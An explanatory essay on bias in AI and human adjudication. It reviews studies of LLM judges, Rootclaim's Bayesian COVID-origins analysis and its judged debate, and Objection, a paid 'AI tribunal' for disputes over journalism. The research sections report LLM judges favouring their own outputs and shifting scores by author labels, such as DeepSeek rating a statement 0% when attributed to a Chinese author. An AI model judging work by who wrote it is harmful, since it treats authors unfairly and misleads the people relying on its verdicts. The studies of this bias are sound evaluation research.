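Hiding names can remove only the part of a bias that comes from knowing the source. To isolate that part, Chae, Kim and colleagues gave judges material with no writing style to recognise (*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, 2026). Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a shared pool of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7.

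Without labels, most models gave their own sets higher scores. This self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge strictness and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. With those two included, a preference of 0.18 points remained.

The researchers then told judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Half of these labels were false. Sets with the "own" label scored 0.43 points higher than sets with the "other" label, whether or not the label was true. Six of the ten judges raised scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "other" label, but GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for "other" and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them for "own". In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

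Labels that describe a human author can have a much larger effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, either with no author given or with one of nine descriptions of the author. Average agreement was above 90% when no author was given, but it fell in all four models when the author was described as "a person from China".

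DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, had the largest fall in agreement, at 6.2 percentage points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On the same topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.2 points and that of OpenAI's o3-mini by 2.6.

DeepSeek's explanations suggest how this happens. It rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. With the label present, DeepSeek judged whether the author ought to make the argument instead of judging the argument itself. An operator could detect this effect by swapping labels and prevent it by removing them.

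The effect of labelling text with its author is hard to predict. When Germani and Spitale told each of four models that it had written a statement, three agreed with the statement less, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found. In the medical study, showing the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

*Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland, 2026) examined whether such effects are large enough to matter. Five models extracted explanations of how programmes work from a published evidence review, and a judge from each model family scored all the extractions from 0 to 3 with cues to their source. Four of the five judges initially appeared to favour their own family. Part of this apparent favouritism came from differences in strictness, because a lenient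 judge gives every family high scores, including its own.

After adjusting for strictness, the researchers compared each judge's remaining preference for its own model family with how much its scores changed when it scored the same item again. The preference was smaller than this drift for Gemini, Grok and Qwen, and borderline for Claude and Codex. A preference smaller than the drift could still affect a verdict, because only the drift averages out over many items.

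### When the text reveals its author

Hiding the names removed none of the self-preference in the medical study. The judges must have been responding to the style of the answers or the opinions in them. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*.

In one study, five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their reasoning. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's, in pairs where exactly one was correct. The three larger models were more accurate judges overall but worse at rejecting their own wrong answers. A judge was also more likely to favour a wrong answer if it could recognise the answer as its own (a correlation of 0.63).

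Replacing two words in a judging model's own answer with synonyms made the model less likely to recognise the answer as its own and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. Human raters considered the original and altered versions equal in quality, so the effect probably didn't come from making the answers worse.

Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise by having the judge rewrite the competitor's answer in its own words. Self-preference increased, even though the rewriting should have removed any remaining difference in style. The judges could no longer choose by style, so they chose the answer they agreed with. The researchers conclude that eliminating self-preference would require a judge whose decisions don't depend on what it believes is correct. They suggest the more modest aim of stopping judges from relying too heavily on their existing beliefs.

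Stronger models may also be harder to blind. In the physics study, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 correctly classified all 32 anonymous plans as human or AI, while human reviewers correctly classified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. The AI reviewers' reasons included uniform five-step structures and round-number timelines in the AI plans, and specific citations and technical details in the human ones.

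Recognising the author may not have caused the higher scores. In a separate run, a model scored every plan before guessing who wrote it, and the gap was still about a point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised only 67% of the AI plans and had a gap about half as large, which suggests recognition may have played some part. But it is a weaker model and might have scored the plans differently for other reasons.

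In a scientific dispute, a paper's content often also reveals which side it supports, as the outlier study's abstract did in the predictive coding pipeline. Blinding can hide an author's reputation, nationality or employer, but hiding the paper's side would mean removing the argument that the judge is supposed to assess.

### Agreement with human experts

Two large studies from 2026 found very different levels of agreement between AI judges and human experts. If a judge's scores are similar to the experts', an operator might argue that the judge's biases can't matter much.

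Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, sent scientists AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. In response, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. Three LLM judges used the same rubric and scale, but no judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension. The judges scored most hypotheses in the upper middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference.

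In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) collected theories from 73 researchers and 25 models about which kinds of academic papers discuss racial or gender inequality. An LLM rated all the theories, and two senior academics rated a random subset, without knowing who had written them. The human and LLM ratings correlated at 0.82.

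The scientists rated ideas about their own research, while the two academics were outsiders comparing other people's theories. The scientists may have known about failed experiments or practical obstacles that no model could find in the paper. They also rated hypotheses as more feasible and probable when these resembled their own, so some of the disagreement may reflect the scientists' biases.

The range of quality probably differed too. Suppose a human score and an LLM score each equal an idea's true quality plus a separate random error. Their correlation is then

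$$r = \frac{V}{V + E}$$

where $V$ is the variance of quality among the ideas and $E$ is the variance of each rater's error. If $E$ is 1, the correlation is 0.82 when $V$ is 4.5, but only 0.35 when $V$ is 0.54. The raters are equally reliable in both cases, but quality in the second set varies only about a third as widely. This could explain some of the difference between the studies. All the hypotheses in the first study came from AI models working from the same kind of summary, while the second mixed short human theories with AI theories two to three times as long.

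Differences in how people use a rating scale can't fully explain the LLM judges' poor results. Bao and colleagues removed those differences by also comparing pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The LLM judges did little better than chance at picking the one the scientist considered more novel, and one did worse. A model that the researchers trained on scientists' ratings reached 69% accuracy for novelty in biology, so the ratings did contain a pattern that a judge could learn. Rival theories in a dispute are often close in quality, so the low correlation is the more relevant warning for an adjudicator.

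A high correlation between LLM and human ratings can also come from a shared bias, which the correlation won't reveal. Li and colleagues checked the theories against patterns in a large set of papers. The LLM gave higher quality ratings to theories with more causal steps, but those theories' predictions were no more accurate. The human raters gave similar scores, so they were probably impressed by the same complexity. Some of the AI theories' high ratings may have been deserved, since AI predictions were more accurate than human ones on two of the four tasks.

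Correlation can even miss a bias that only one of the raters has. Imagine an LLM that copies an expert's scores exactly, except that it adds one point to every paper supporting theory A. Half the papers support A, and the expert's scores have a standard deviation of one point and the same average on both sides. The correlation between the expert and the LLM is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25}} \approx 0.89$$

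This correlation is higher than the 0.82 in the theory study, yet the expert judges a tie and the LLM has A winning by one point. An operator who reports only a correlation with experts could miss this disagreement. Comparing the average difference between human and LLM scores for each side would reveal it.

### What the operator still knows

An operator who writes the rubric can remove every name from the documents and still know exactly which side each criterion is likely to help. A blinded judge would have received the same definitions from the glossary for predictive coding. If the operator prefers the more elaborate theory, "depth of explanation" may seem a natural criterion to add, and both human and AI raters may reward it even when the extra detail predicts nothing.

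In the medical study, removing the rubric left self-preference almost unchanged, which suggests that a judge's bias and a rubric's bias need separate remedies. Even a judge with no self-preference would still apply a biased rubric as written.

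## Rootclaim's COVID-19 origins analysis before outside judges

Rootclaim is a project that applies a mathematical formula to disputed questions, such as who carried out a chemical attack in Syria. People supply the numbers and the formula combines them. No LLM judge takes part, and the formula has no self-preference and can't recognise an author's style. But it can still turn an operator's beliefs into a verdict, as an AI adjudicator with a biased rubric can. Rootclaim may soon be more like an AI adjudicator, because its whole team is now teaching AI models this kind of reasoning so that it can analyse every public controversy as it happens.

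### How small leanings multiply

A Rootclaim analysis begins with rival hypotheses and starting odds drawn from past cases. Analysts then list the evidence and ask how likely each item would be if each hypothesis were true. Rootclaim's *Inside the Calculation* uses the example of a wet lawn. The lawn is certain to be wet if it is raining, and has perhaps a 25% chance of being wet if it is sunny, because the sprinklers run every fourth day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of rain. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio for each item:

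$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(E_i \mid H_1)}{P(E_i \mid H_2)}$$

If the odds of rain were 1 to 3 before anyone saw the lawn, they are now 4 to 3, or 57%.

Simple multiplication counts evidence twice if two items have a common cause. Rootclaim therefore groups related items and estimates each group assuming the earlier ones are true. Rootclaim concludes that "if the inputs are right, the outputs are indisputable". That is correct, but the whole dispute is then about the inputs, some of which are guesses.

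Suppose an analysis has ten independent items, and the analyst shades each likelihood ratio by a factor of two in the same direction. The final odds shift by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which would turn even odds into 99.9% certainty even if the items had no evidential value. Each error could look reasonable, since few people could say whether an event with no statistics behind it had a 20% or a 40% chance. If the errors went in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the typical net error would be a factor of about nine. In a weighted average, by contrast, adding one point to every score raises the average by only one point.

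Rootclaim has a safeguard against this. According to its *FAQ*, analysts who are unsure of an estimate skew it towards the less likely hypothesis. Rootclaim later gave this policy as its main explanation for losing $100,000.

### From 111 to 1 against to 28 to 1 in favour

Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) compared four hypotheses. The two that matter here are that the virus passed naturally from animals to people, and that it escaped by accident from a laboratory doing gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities. The natural hypothesis started at 78% and laboratory escape at 0.7%, so the odds were about 111 to 1 against escape. Nine groups of evidence then changed the odds between them:

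| Evidence | Effect on the odds of laboratory escape |
|---|---|
| Outbreak began in Wuhan, home of a major coronavirus laboratory | × 20 |
| No natural source nearby, but an early cluster at a market | ÷ 2 |
| Genome resembles parts of two different viruses | × 8 |
| Furin cleavage site, a feature that helps the virus enter cells | × 8 |
| Virus already well adapted to humans | × 2 |
| Lax procedures at the Wuhan laboratory | × 2 |
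| Laboratory's apparent efforts to distance itself | × 2 |
| Chinese government's secrecy | × 1.5 |
| No whistleblowers or published records of the virus | ÷ 2.4 |

Together these multiply the odds by 3,200. Laboratory escape finished at 89% and natural origin at 3.2%, or about 28 to 1.

Dividing each of the nine effects by 1.45 would make the two hypotheses equally likely. The 20 would become about 14 and each 8 about 5.5, and few readers would notice changes that small. Multiplying each effect by 1.45 instead would raise the odds to nearly 800 to 1.

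### The debate

Saar Wilf, the entrepreneur who founded Rootclaim, offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Rootclaim says he is its only source of funding and that this frees it from political and commercial bias. But by the time of the debate, he stood to lose the money and damage his method's reputation if the case for a laboratory origin failed. His opponent, Peter Miller, a self-described physics student, programmer and mountaineer, had staked the same amount and was more than 90% convinced that the laboratory hypothesis was false.

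The fullest account is Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander wasn't entirely detached either, since he was paid $1,000 to hold the stakes in escrow. His estimate of the probability of a natural origin rose from close to 50% to 90%.

Wilf and Miller advertised for judges on a forum for the blog's readers and agreed on two. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a Stanford PhD and a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with a PhD from MIT and experience in mathematical virology. The debaters paid each of them $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Each judge gave a separate verdict and could declare a draw.

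The three sessions covered the early cases, the virus's genetics and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides had an hour and a half to argue, followed by three hours of questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place in the genetics session.

Much of the argument concerned the Huanan Seafood Market, where vendors sold live wild animals. The first confirmed patient was a vendor there, and half of the first 40 patients had links to it. Miller argued that a virus from a laboratory could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan, and that only about one resident in 10,000 worked at the market. Wilf replied that the market was crowded and badly ventilated, that doctors had looked harder for cases connected to it, and that later outbreaks in China had also begun at seafood markets. Miller blamed those outbreaks on infected frozen goods. He added that officials began looking for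 market links only on 30 December, too late to have affected the earliest cases.

Deigin pointed out that the virus that causes COVID-19 is the only one of roughly 1,500 known viruses in its group that has a furin cleavage site. The Wuhan laboratory had joined a 2018 grant proposal to add such sites to bat viruses. Miller answered that the proposal was rejected, that it assigned the engineering to an American university, and that the site has an awkward form no engineer would have chosen.

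Both judges decided for Miller. Alexander fitted their calculations and Wilf's into a common table, though he warned that the analyses had different structures and that he had probably made mistakes. The odds in it come to:

| | Market cluster alone | All the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 2 to 1 for natural origin | 533 to 1 for laboratory |
| Stansifer | 2,000 to 1 for natural origin | 1,300 to 1 for natural origin |
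| van Treuren | 1,000 to 1 for natural origin | 285 to 1 for natural origin |

Readers can use the table to change one input and keep the others. With Wilf's figure for the market, Stansifer's odds for a natural origin fall from 1,300 to 1 to 1.3 to 1, and van Treuren's become 1.8 to 1 for a laboratory. With Stansifer's figure, Wilf's analysis favours a natural origin by 1.9 to 1. Wilf told Alexander that a laboratory leak would be the "clear winner" if the market evidence proved weak. He was right about how much depends on the market, but with the judges' other numbers the result would have been close to a tie.

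### Cautious and extreme probabilities

Wilf wrote in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024) that Rootclaim had made the best case it could for the other side and so "never provided extremely low conditional probabilities under zoonosis", meaning natural origin, while Miller had offered extreme numbers. According to Wilf, Rootclaim lost because the judges, when they couldn't decide between the two sides, ended up with something like an average, which favoured whoever had been less cautious.

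The arithmetic behind this complaint is sound. If each side has one good piece of evidence and treats the other's as worthless (1 to 1), the cautious side might rate its own at 20 to 1 and the bold side might rate its own at 10,000 to 1. A judge who takes the geometric mean of the two sides' ratings gets 4.5 to 1 for the first item and 100 to 1 for the second, so the bold side wins by 22 to 1. Wilf said he could have argued that the furin cleavage site had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving naturally, but he used 1 in 20 to allow for errors in his own reasoning.

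He also objected in principle to very large ratios. Laboratories mix up DNA samples far more often than one time in a billion, so a match at a crime scene can't be billion-to-one evidence, even if only one innocent person in a billion would match by chance. Alexander accepted the point but noted that people can overdo it. Someone who lists 100 ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow, and gives each a 1% chance to avoid overconfidence, will conclude that it has only about a 37% chance of rising.

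Miller's 1 in 10,000 is the chance of the first cluster appearing at the market if the virus came from a laboratory. To get a likelihood ratio, it must be compared with the chance of the same cluster under a natural origin. Wilf put that chance below 3%, because the first SARS virus had mostly reached people through restaurants and other food handlers. At 3%, the ratio falls from 10,000 to 300. Wilf also thought it overconfident to give the market less than a 1% chance of hosting the first cluster after a leak. With both figures, 3% and 1%, the ratio is 3. After discussing this with Wilf, Alexander cut his own figure from 10,000 to 500, partly as a general allowance for how strongly Wilf disagreed.

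It is less clear that the judges averaged anything. Alexander's table puts Miller's market figure at 4,000 to 1. The simple average of that and Wilf's 2 to 1 is about 2,000 to 1, which was Stansifer's number. But a judge who found Miller's argument convincing and trimmed his figure slightly would have reached the same number. Both judges also played down their calculations. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence and added a calculation because it seemed only fair after criticising Rootclaim's. Van Treuren also reasoned by intuition and was relieved when the result agreed with his calculation. He thought the formal method made reasoning easier to read but no more objective, since he still relied on intuition to choose the data and values.

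Miller showed a slide that multiplied about twenty steps together to get odds of 5 × 10²⁵ to 1. This is a mistake if the steps are connected. For example, a scientist who makes one odd choice about a furin cleavage site is more likely to make another. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander apologised for presenting Miller's extreme odds as partly serious, and said Miller had convinced him they were "100% trolling".

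### Choosing the coincidences

Estimating each probability cautiously doesn't help if the list of evidence is lopsided. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* makes this criticism of a different set of arguments for a laboratory leak, but the criticism applies to any analysis that multiplies coincidences. Nobody listed in advance which features of a virus would count as suspicious. If someone checks 50 independent features, each with a 1-in-50 chance of looking odd, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

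The essay applies this to two of the strongest pieces of evidence. Nobody can say how surprising the 2018 grant proposal is, however damning it looks, because nobody seems to have checked how many laboratories in other cities had proposed or done similar work. The furin cleavage site is rare among related viruses, but any virus that causes a pandemic is likely to have some rare feature. The essay then makes an equally hasty case for the other side. It treats the market as one of 1,000 busy indoor places, squares the odds because the virus may have crossed to humans there twice, and gets a million to one. It warns readers not to take that number seriously either.

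The evidence Rootclaim lists has changed over time. In 2020, Rootclaim multiplied the odds of a laboratory escape by 8 because the virus resembled two others. Without that item, the result would have been 3.5 to 1 instead of 28 to 1. Alexander's table has no separate line for it, yet Rootclaim now puts the probability of a laboratory origin at 94%, up from 89%. The higher figure could reflect better evidence replacing weaker evidence, or analysts who were confident of the answer finding new reasons for it.

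The same suspicion can apply to Miller, who also arrived with a firm view. After the debate, a possible intermediate strain of the virus and early drafts of the grant proposal emerged. Wilf and Deigin called it an "interesting coincidence" that the new evidence favoured them, and Miller had an answer to each item. Alexander ignored both sides' readings, since people tend to think new evidence supports what they already believe.

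### Two judges and a gifted debater

Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller knew far more than Rootclaim did. Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. Knowing more is a good reason to win, but it can also make a case look stronger than it is, because an expert can win many small exchanges that hardly affect the answer. A prediction market on who would win the debate opened at 70–30 for the laboratory-leak side and moved towards Miller as the videos came out. A separate market on whether the leak happened fell only from about 70% to 60%. Bettors may have thought Miller debated well without accepting his conclusion, although Alexander points out that many of them probably never watched.

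Two matching verdicts are also weaker evidence than they look, because both judges heard the same speakers make the same points. Before the debate, Miller estimated that an unbiased judge had a 20% chance of voting for a laboratory origin. The chance that both would do so was 4% (0.2²) if their errors were independent, but about 10% if their votes were as correlated as the errors of the nine language models in Kohli's test. The debate also produced no new data about the virus, whereas an experiment that both sides had agreed on beforehand might have.

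The judges could test whether Rootclaim's conclusion followed from the evidence or from Rootclaim's reading of it. Both had relevant training. They heard the operator, Wilf, explain his method at length, tried it themselves and got the opposite answer. Wilf can say that they used it badly, but then the verdict depends on who makes the estimates.

Because both sides had accepted the judges, the result was hard to dismiss as rigged. Rootclaim's rules require judges who have relevant experience and have never endorsed either side, and the two sides split the money if the judges disagree. Such judges are hard to find. Wilf's planned debate with Steve Kirsch, a businessman who campaigns against vaccines, had been stuck on the choice of judges for a year. Alexander doubts that this approach works at all for a question like whether the earth is flat, because anyone sensible has already made up their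 mind.

The verdict didn't settle the argument. Rootclaim says that its mistakes in structuring the debate led the judges to pick the less likely hypothesis. Its default format is now a month of written exchanges, with the judges commenting after each turn, followed by a live session limited to material already covered in writing. Miller declined Wilf's offer of a rematch. In *COVID origins debate* (2024), Wilf complained that Alexander hadn't taken the time to understand the analysis. The market evidence is also still disputed. Weissman (2026), whose own Bayesian analysis favours a laboratory origin, argues that the statistics behind the market theory don't fit it well, but adds that this doesn't bear directly on other theories of a natural origin.

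Alexander suggested that Wilf should stop debating and train five people in the method, then see whether they independently reach the same answers to hard questions. If some of the five initially believed in a laboratory leak and others in a natural origin, the spread in their answers would come close to measuring the operator effect. Rootclaim could run a cheaper version on the AI models it is training, by giving the same model one list of evidence from Wilf and another from Miller.

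## Objection, a paid AI tribunal for disputes over journalism

Objection, a company with an "AI tribunal" for disputed news stories, charges only the person who complains about a story and lets that person choose which statement the tribunal judges. In the Rootclaim debate, by contrast, the two sides agreed on their judges and both paid them. Aron D'Souza, an Australian lawyer, launched Objection on 15 April 2026 with backing from the technology investor Peter Thiel, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*. The two men had worked together on a lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip and news site Gawker. After Objection had operated for about six weeks, the company took its website down to rebuild it.

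### From complaint to verdict

Anyone with $2,000 could file a complaint. The Daily Beast pointed out that this included competitors, political opponents and strangers, as well as the subject of a story. Objection's *Objector FAQ* describes the process. The complainant, or "objector", picked a statement in an article, explained what they took it to allege, and paid for an investigation. The author could offer a correction, a retraction or an apology, which the objector could refuse. Investigators then gathered evidence, and after a countdown the tribunal ruled the statement true or false, or found the evidence insufficient.

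The verdict was binding only if both sides had agreed to arbitration. If the journalist ignored the case, Objection published a verdict anyway. The company advised clients to get the journalist's agreement early. Popular Information's *An oligarch's dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* describes a template contract for journalists to sign before an interview, which commits them to letting Objection arbitrate any dispute.

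Smith (2026) reported in *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire* that fees were as high as $15,000 and that a higher fee bought a more experienced investigator. D'Souza said the investigator at the top price might be a former CIA or FBI agent.

The evidence went to five LLM judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral. Each voted on the balance of probabilities, and the company's software counted the votes. Objection's *How AI-Powered Judgments Work* compares the panel to a jury that considers only the evidence before it. Another system, the "Judicial-Purpose Transformer", instructs the models to eliminate biases and hallucinations, but the document doesn't explain how they would do this.

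### What an anonymous source was worth

Objection ranked evidence by its "proximity to the underlying event", according to The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*. Court filings, emails and transaction records ranked highest, and anonymous sources without a traceable origin ranked lowest. D'Souza told Ward-Brennan in *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel* that an anonymous source ranked "as low as a rumour" because nobody can replicate what the source says.

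This rule can decide a case. Suppose a story starts at even odds of being true and rests on three independent anonymous sources, and the company it accuses has issued a denial. If each source triples the odds and the denial halves them, the odds that the story is true are 13.5 to 1 (93%). If each source counts as little more than a rumour and multiplies the odds by only 1.1, the same evidence gives odds of 0.67 to 1 (40%), so the story is probably false.

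D'Souza could answer that tripling the odds is too generous for a source no reader can check, but an editor often can check the source. SAN's policy, which it describes as typical of established outlets, requires the reporter and an editor to know who the source is. The low weight reflects what the tribunal can verify, and it would be more accurate to call such a story unverified than false. The tribunal could have ruled "insufficient evidence", though that would still have left a well-sourced story looking doubtful.

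D'Souza's solution was for journalists to upload information identifying their sources. In a TechCrunch interview quoted by Popular Information, he said the AI would read it and could conclude that "this is high-quality reporting". A journalist who had promised a source confidentiality would have to trust Objection with the name or accept the low weight.

Verdicts also affected a journalist's reputation score. According to Objection's *Honor Index*, the score runs from 0 to 1000, rising after a judgment in the author's favour and falling after one against. Ward-Brennan reports that anonymous sources, emotive language, clickbait and politicised language in an article also lowered it. Anonymous sourcing could therefore hurt a reporter twice, by weakening the evidence in a case and by lowering the score directly. Refusing to take part could also lower the score. Objection's *How It Works* warns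 that silence "carries reputational consequences", and a sample scorecard that Popular Information saw deducted points for it. In late April the company had not yet published a score for any real journalist.

### Gawker, the fee and the choice of story

Objection called its process "incentive-free". That fairly describes the models, but Salon (2026) argued that trusting such a tool means assuming its builders "have no stake in the outcomes they produce".

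In 2007 a Gawker column revealed that Thiel was gay, and he privately vowed revenge, according to CJR's *How the Gawker Trial Was the Gateway to Trump* (2026). He later secretly put about $10 million into the wrestler Hulk Hogan's lawsuit against Gawker for publishing his sex tape, and D'Souza coordinated the effort. A jury awarded Hogan $140 million, and Gawker went bankrupt in 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that Thiel denied acting only out of revenge and described his aim as "deterrence".

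Thiel said at the time that he wouldn't have funded Hogan's lawsuit if he hadn't thought Gawker was unique. Coda Story's *Peter Thiel is building a parallel justice system* contrasts this with D'Souza's statement on Objection's website that "Gawker was not unique". D'Souza also called Objection a "natural extension" of the lawsuit. Yet Hogan won on invasion of privacy and emotional harm, and nobody disputed that the tape was real, so a tribunal that rules only on whether a statement is true would probably have found for Gawker.

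This history gives D'Souza and Thiel a reason to distrust journalists, which could affect the rules on evidence or which cases staff start. It doesn't show that either man changed a verdict. The cases staff started included disputes over New York Times reporting on David Sacks, a former PayPal executive and associate of Thiel's, and a Wall Street Journal story about Donald Trump and Jeffrey Epstein. They also included one over the right-wing podcaster Candace Owens's false claim that Brigitte Macron is a man.

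Objection also had a financial reason to favour complainants. It needed them to keep paying, and people who lose are less likely to return or recommend it. Courts charge claimants too, but a judge's salary doesn't depend on attracting more of them. D'Souza told Smith "one case like that, and we're set", referring to a possible complaint against the New York Times by a major political or economic figure. Forensic psychologists scored the same offenders differently depending on which side's lawyer had hired them, and Objection's investigators also worked for a fee that one side paid.

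D'Souza said that clients mostly want an independent report clearing them, and a report from a tribunal that always rules for its customers would be worth little. Objection therefore has a reason to rule against some of them, but not necessarily as often as it should. The *Objector FAQ* mentions a bounty that the company distributes after the verdict, but does not explain who receives it or whether the result affects the amount.

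Because objectors choose which stories to challenge, the tribunal's rulings can mislead readers even if every verdict is correct. Suppose two reporters each publish 500 factual statements, 10 of them false. One covers schools, and nobody files a complaint. The other covers billionaires, whose lawyers challenge eight of the false statements and four of the true ones. A perfect tribunal would rule against the second reporter in eight of 12 cases, although both reporters have an error rate of 2%. Errors that flatter a wealthy subject would rarely come up, because the subject has no reason to pay to correct them.

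Objectors controlled which statement the tribunal judged, the initial reading of it, and whether a correction was enough to end the case, although the FAQ says they "fund a process" and "do not control it". They did not control the verdict.

### Five companies' models, one case file

Objection says on its website that "model diversity cancels blind spots". A mixed panel helps less than the number of vendors suggests, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Even five models with no shared errors would not remove any of these conflicts of interest. Before the models voted, D'Souza's company had written the rules on evidence, and the customer had paid for the investigation and chosen the statement.

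One of Objection's first verdicts shows how much can depend on the interpretation of a claim. In 2021 CNN broadcast a claim that the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted a "horse dewormer", ivermectin, as a treatment for Covid-19. Objection found the claim false because Rogan had discussed the human version, which doctors prescribe, not the veterinary product. That verdict is right if "horse dewormer" means the veterinary product. If the phrase means a drug that people also give to horses, CNN's wording is misleading but harder to call false. Five good models could reach a unanimous verdict under either interpretation, so the choice of interpretation matters more than which companies built the models.

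### Sackler v Baum

The best-documented paid case concerned Michael Sackler, a film financier and ethical investor whose family owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. In about 2021 the journalist Gary Baum published a sceptical profile of him in The Hollywood Reporter. It quoted Chuck Collins, who studies inequality at the Institute for Policy Studies, saying Sackler was "seeking an identity makeover" through his investment firm. Sackler filed an objection to the article. D'Souza told Smith that Sackler had heard about Objection through an investor forum.

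On 21 April 2026 an Objection employee emailed Baum to say that "someone has filed an objection against something you wrote". The employee invited him to upload evidence and warned that the outcome would affect his Honor Index score. beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial*, which reprints the opening of Baum's account, describes a web page headed "Sackler v Baum (2026)" with a countdown to the verdict. Baum replied that his magazine stood by the article, and asked to write about the company instead.

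It's hard to see how the tribunal could have tested the remark that Smith says was in dispute. Objection's rules required a "specific, falsifiable statement" and excluded vague opinions. Whether Sackler wanted a new identity is a judgement about motive, unlike the factual question of whether Collins said the words. Under the tribunal's ranking, the best evidence would be private emails about why Sackler founded the firm. He and his colleagues would hold those emails and could decide which to submit.

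On 23 April Smith reported that the case was still under investigation. About a week later, Popular Information wrote that Objection's employees had started every case it was publicly investigating, which doesn't fit with Baum's account of a paid complaint. On 12 June, *The website putting journalists on trial* (Roush, 2026) published further excerpts from Baum's article. In these, D'Souza tells Baum "You're Exhibit A" and treats the verdict on Baum's work as part of a soft launch, adding that "building software is hard". The excerpts don't include the verdict, and the company had by then taken down the website that was supposed to hold a permanent public record of it.

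### D'Souza's case and his critics

D'Souza argued that going to court takes too long and costs too much. He said it took ten years and $10 million to get justice for Hogan, who was world-famous but still couldn't afford to sue on his own. He said the system mainly benefits lawyers who bill thousands of dollars an hour. Objection promised a result in as little as three days. D'Souza argued that wealthy people could use it too, since many want a false story corrected without the publicity of a trial.

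D'Souza also argued that the press judges others without facing comparable judgment. In its launch statement, Objection said news outlets pronounce "verdicts on reputations" while no one has an efficient way to examine their claims. A few families own many of the largest outlets, and a 2025 Gallup survey put Americans' trust in the media at 28%. He told The Intercept that scientists face peer review and don't rely on anonymous sources, and asked why journalists shouldn't publish the evidence behind their stories.

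Finally, he called human judges "fallible" and overworked, and said that AI doesn't get tired or hungry or favour attractive defendants. He cited a paper by two University of Chicago legal scholars. According to The Intercept, an AI cited judicial precedent 99% of the time in one test, compared with 61% for human judges. The scholars rejected the conclusion that the AI was the better judge, because it decided cases as law students do. Following precedent consistently is also a different skill from working out whether a disputed event happened.

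Viet Dinh, a former chief legal officer of Fox Corp, supported Objection, but most of the media lawyers and journalists reporters asked did not. Gideon Benaim, who chairs the Society of Media Lawyers, told Smith that new ways to hold the media accountable deserve to be taken seriously. He asked who the investigators were, how the company selected them, what standards they had to meet, and why anyone would choose the tribunal over courts with established safeguards.

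The Intercept found a case in which Objection was investigating Hannah Broughton of The Mirror over a report that Amazon employees had to work around a dead colleague. Broughton had credited the story to another outlet, The Western Edge. The evidence file included other articles that repeated The Western Edge's reporting, but not the original article. Objection listed the person in charge only as an "anonymous investigator", even though it had told users that it didn't allow anonymous participation. D'Souza said he would publish the name when the case ended. He explained that a rich person might try to bribe the investigator, which is similar to the reasons journalists have for protecting their sources.

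Franz Wild, editor-in-chief of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, warned that the tribunal might misjudge reporting unless journalists handed over material that could endanger their sources, which courts generally don't require. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology rejected the idea that an algorithm is unbiased, since people decide what it should prioritise. The defamation lawyer Chris Mattei said that Objection "seems like a high-tech protection racket for the rich and powerful" (Williamson, 2026, *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists*).

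D'Souza is right about the cost of litigation. A nurse or shopkeeper wrongly accused of theft by a newspaper has few good options, and $2,000 is far less than a lawsuit costs. But he told Baum that his ideal customer was someone like Sackler, with "low distribution but high wealth". The point about unreviewed judgment also applies to his own company. Journalists can be sued for libel, and in Britain they can also be held to editorial codes, whereas a journalist who lost at Objection could appeal only under conditions that Objection defined.

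### Offline after six weeks

The company took the service down in late May 2026 and replaced the homepage with a notice that it was "rebuilding for an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told The Intercept that customers had asked for more complex investigations, "with much higher willingness to pay". On 2 June Williamson reported that D'Souza planned to relaunch after "significant retooling", without details. The service does not appear to have relaunched.

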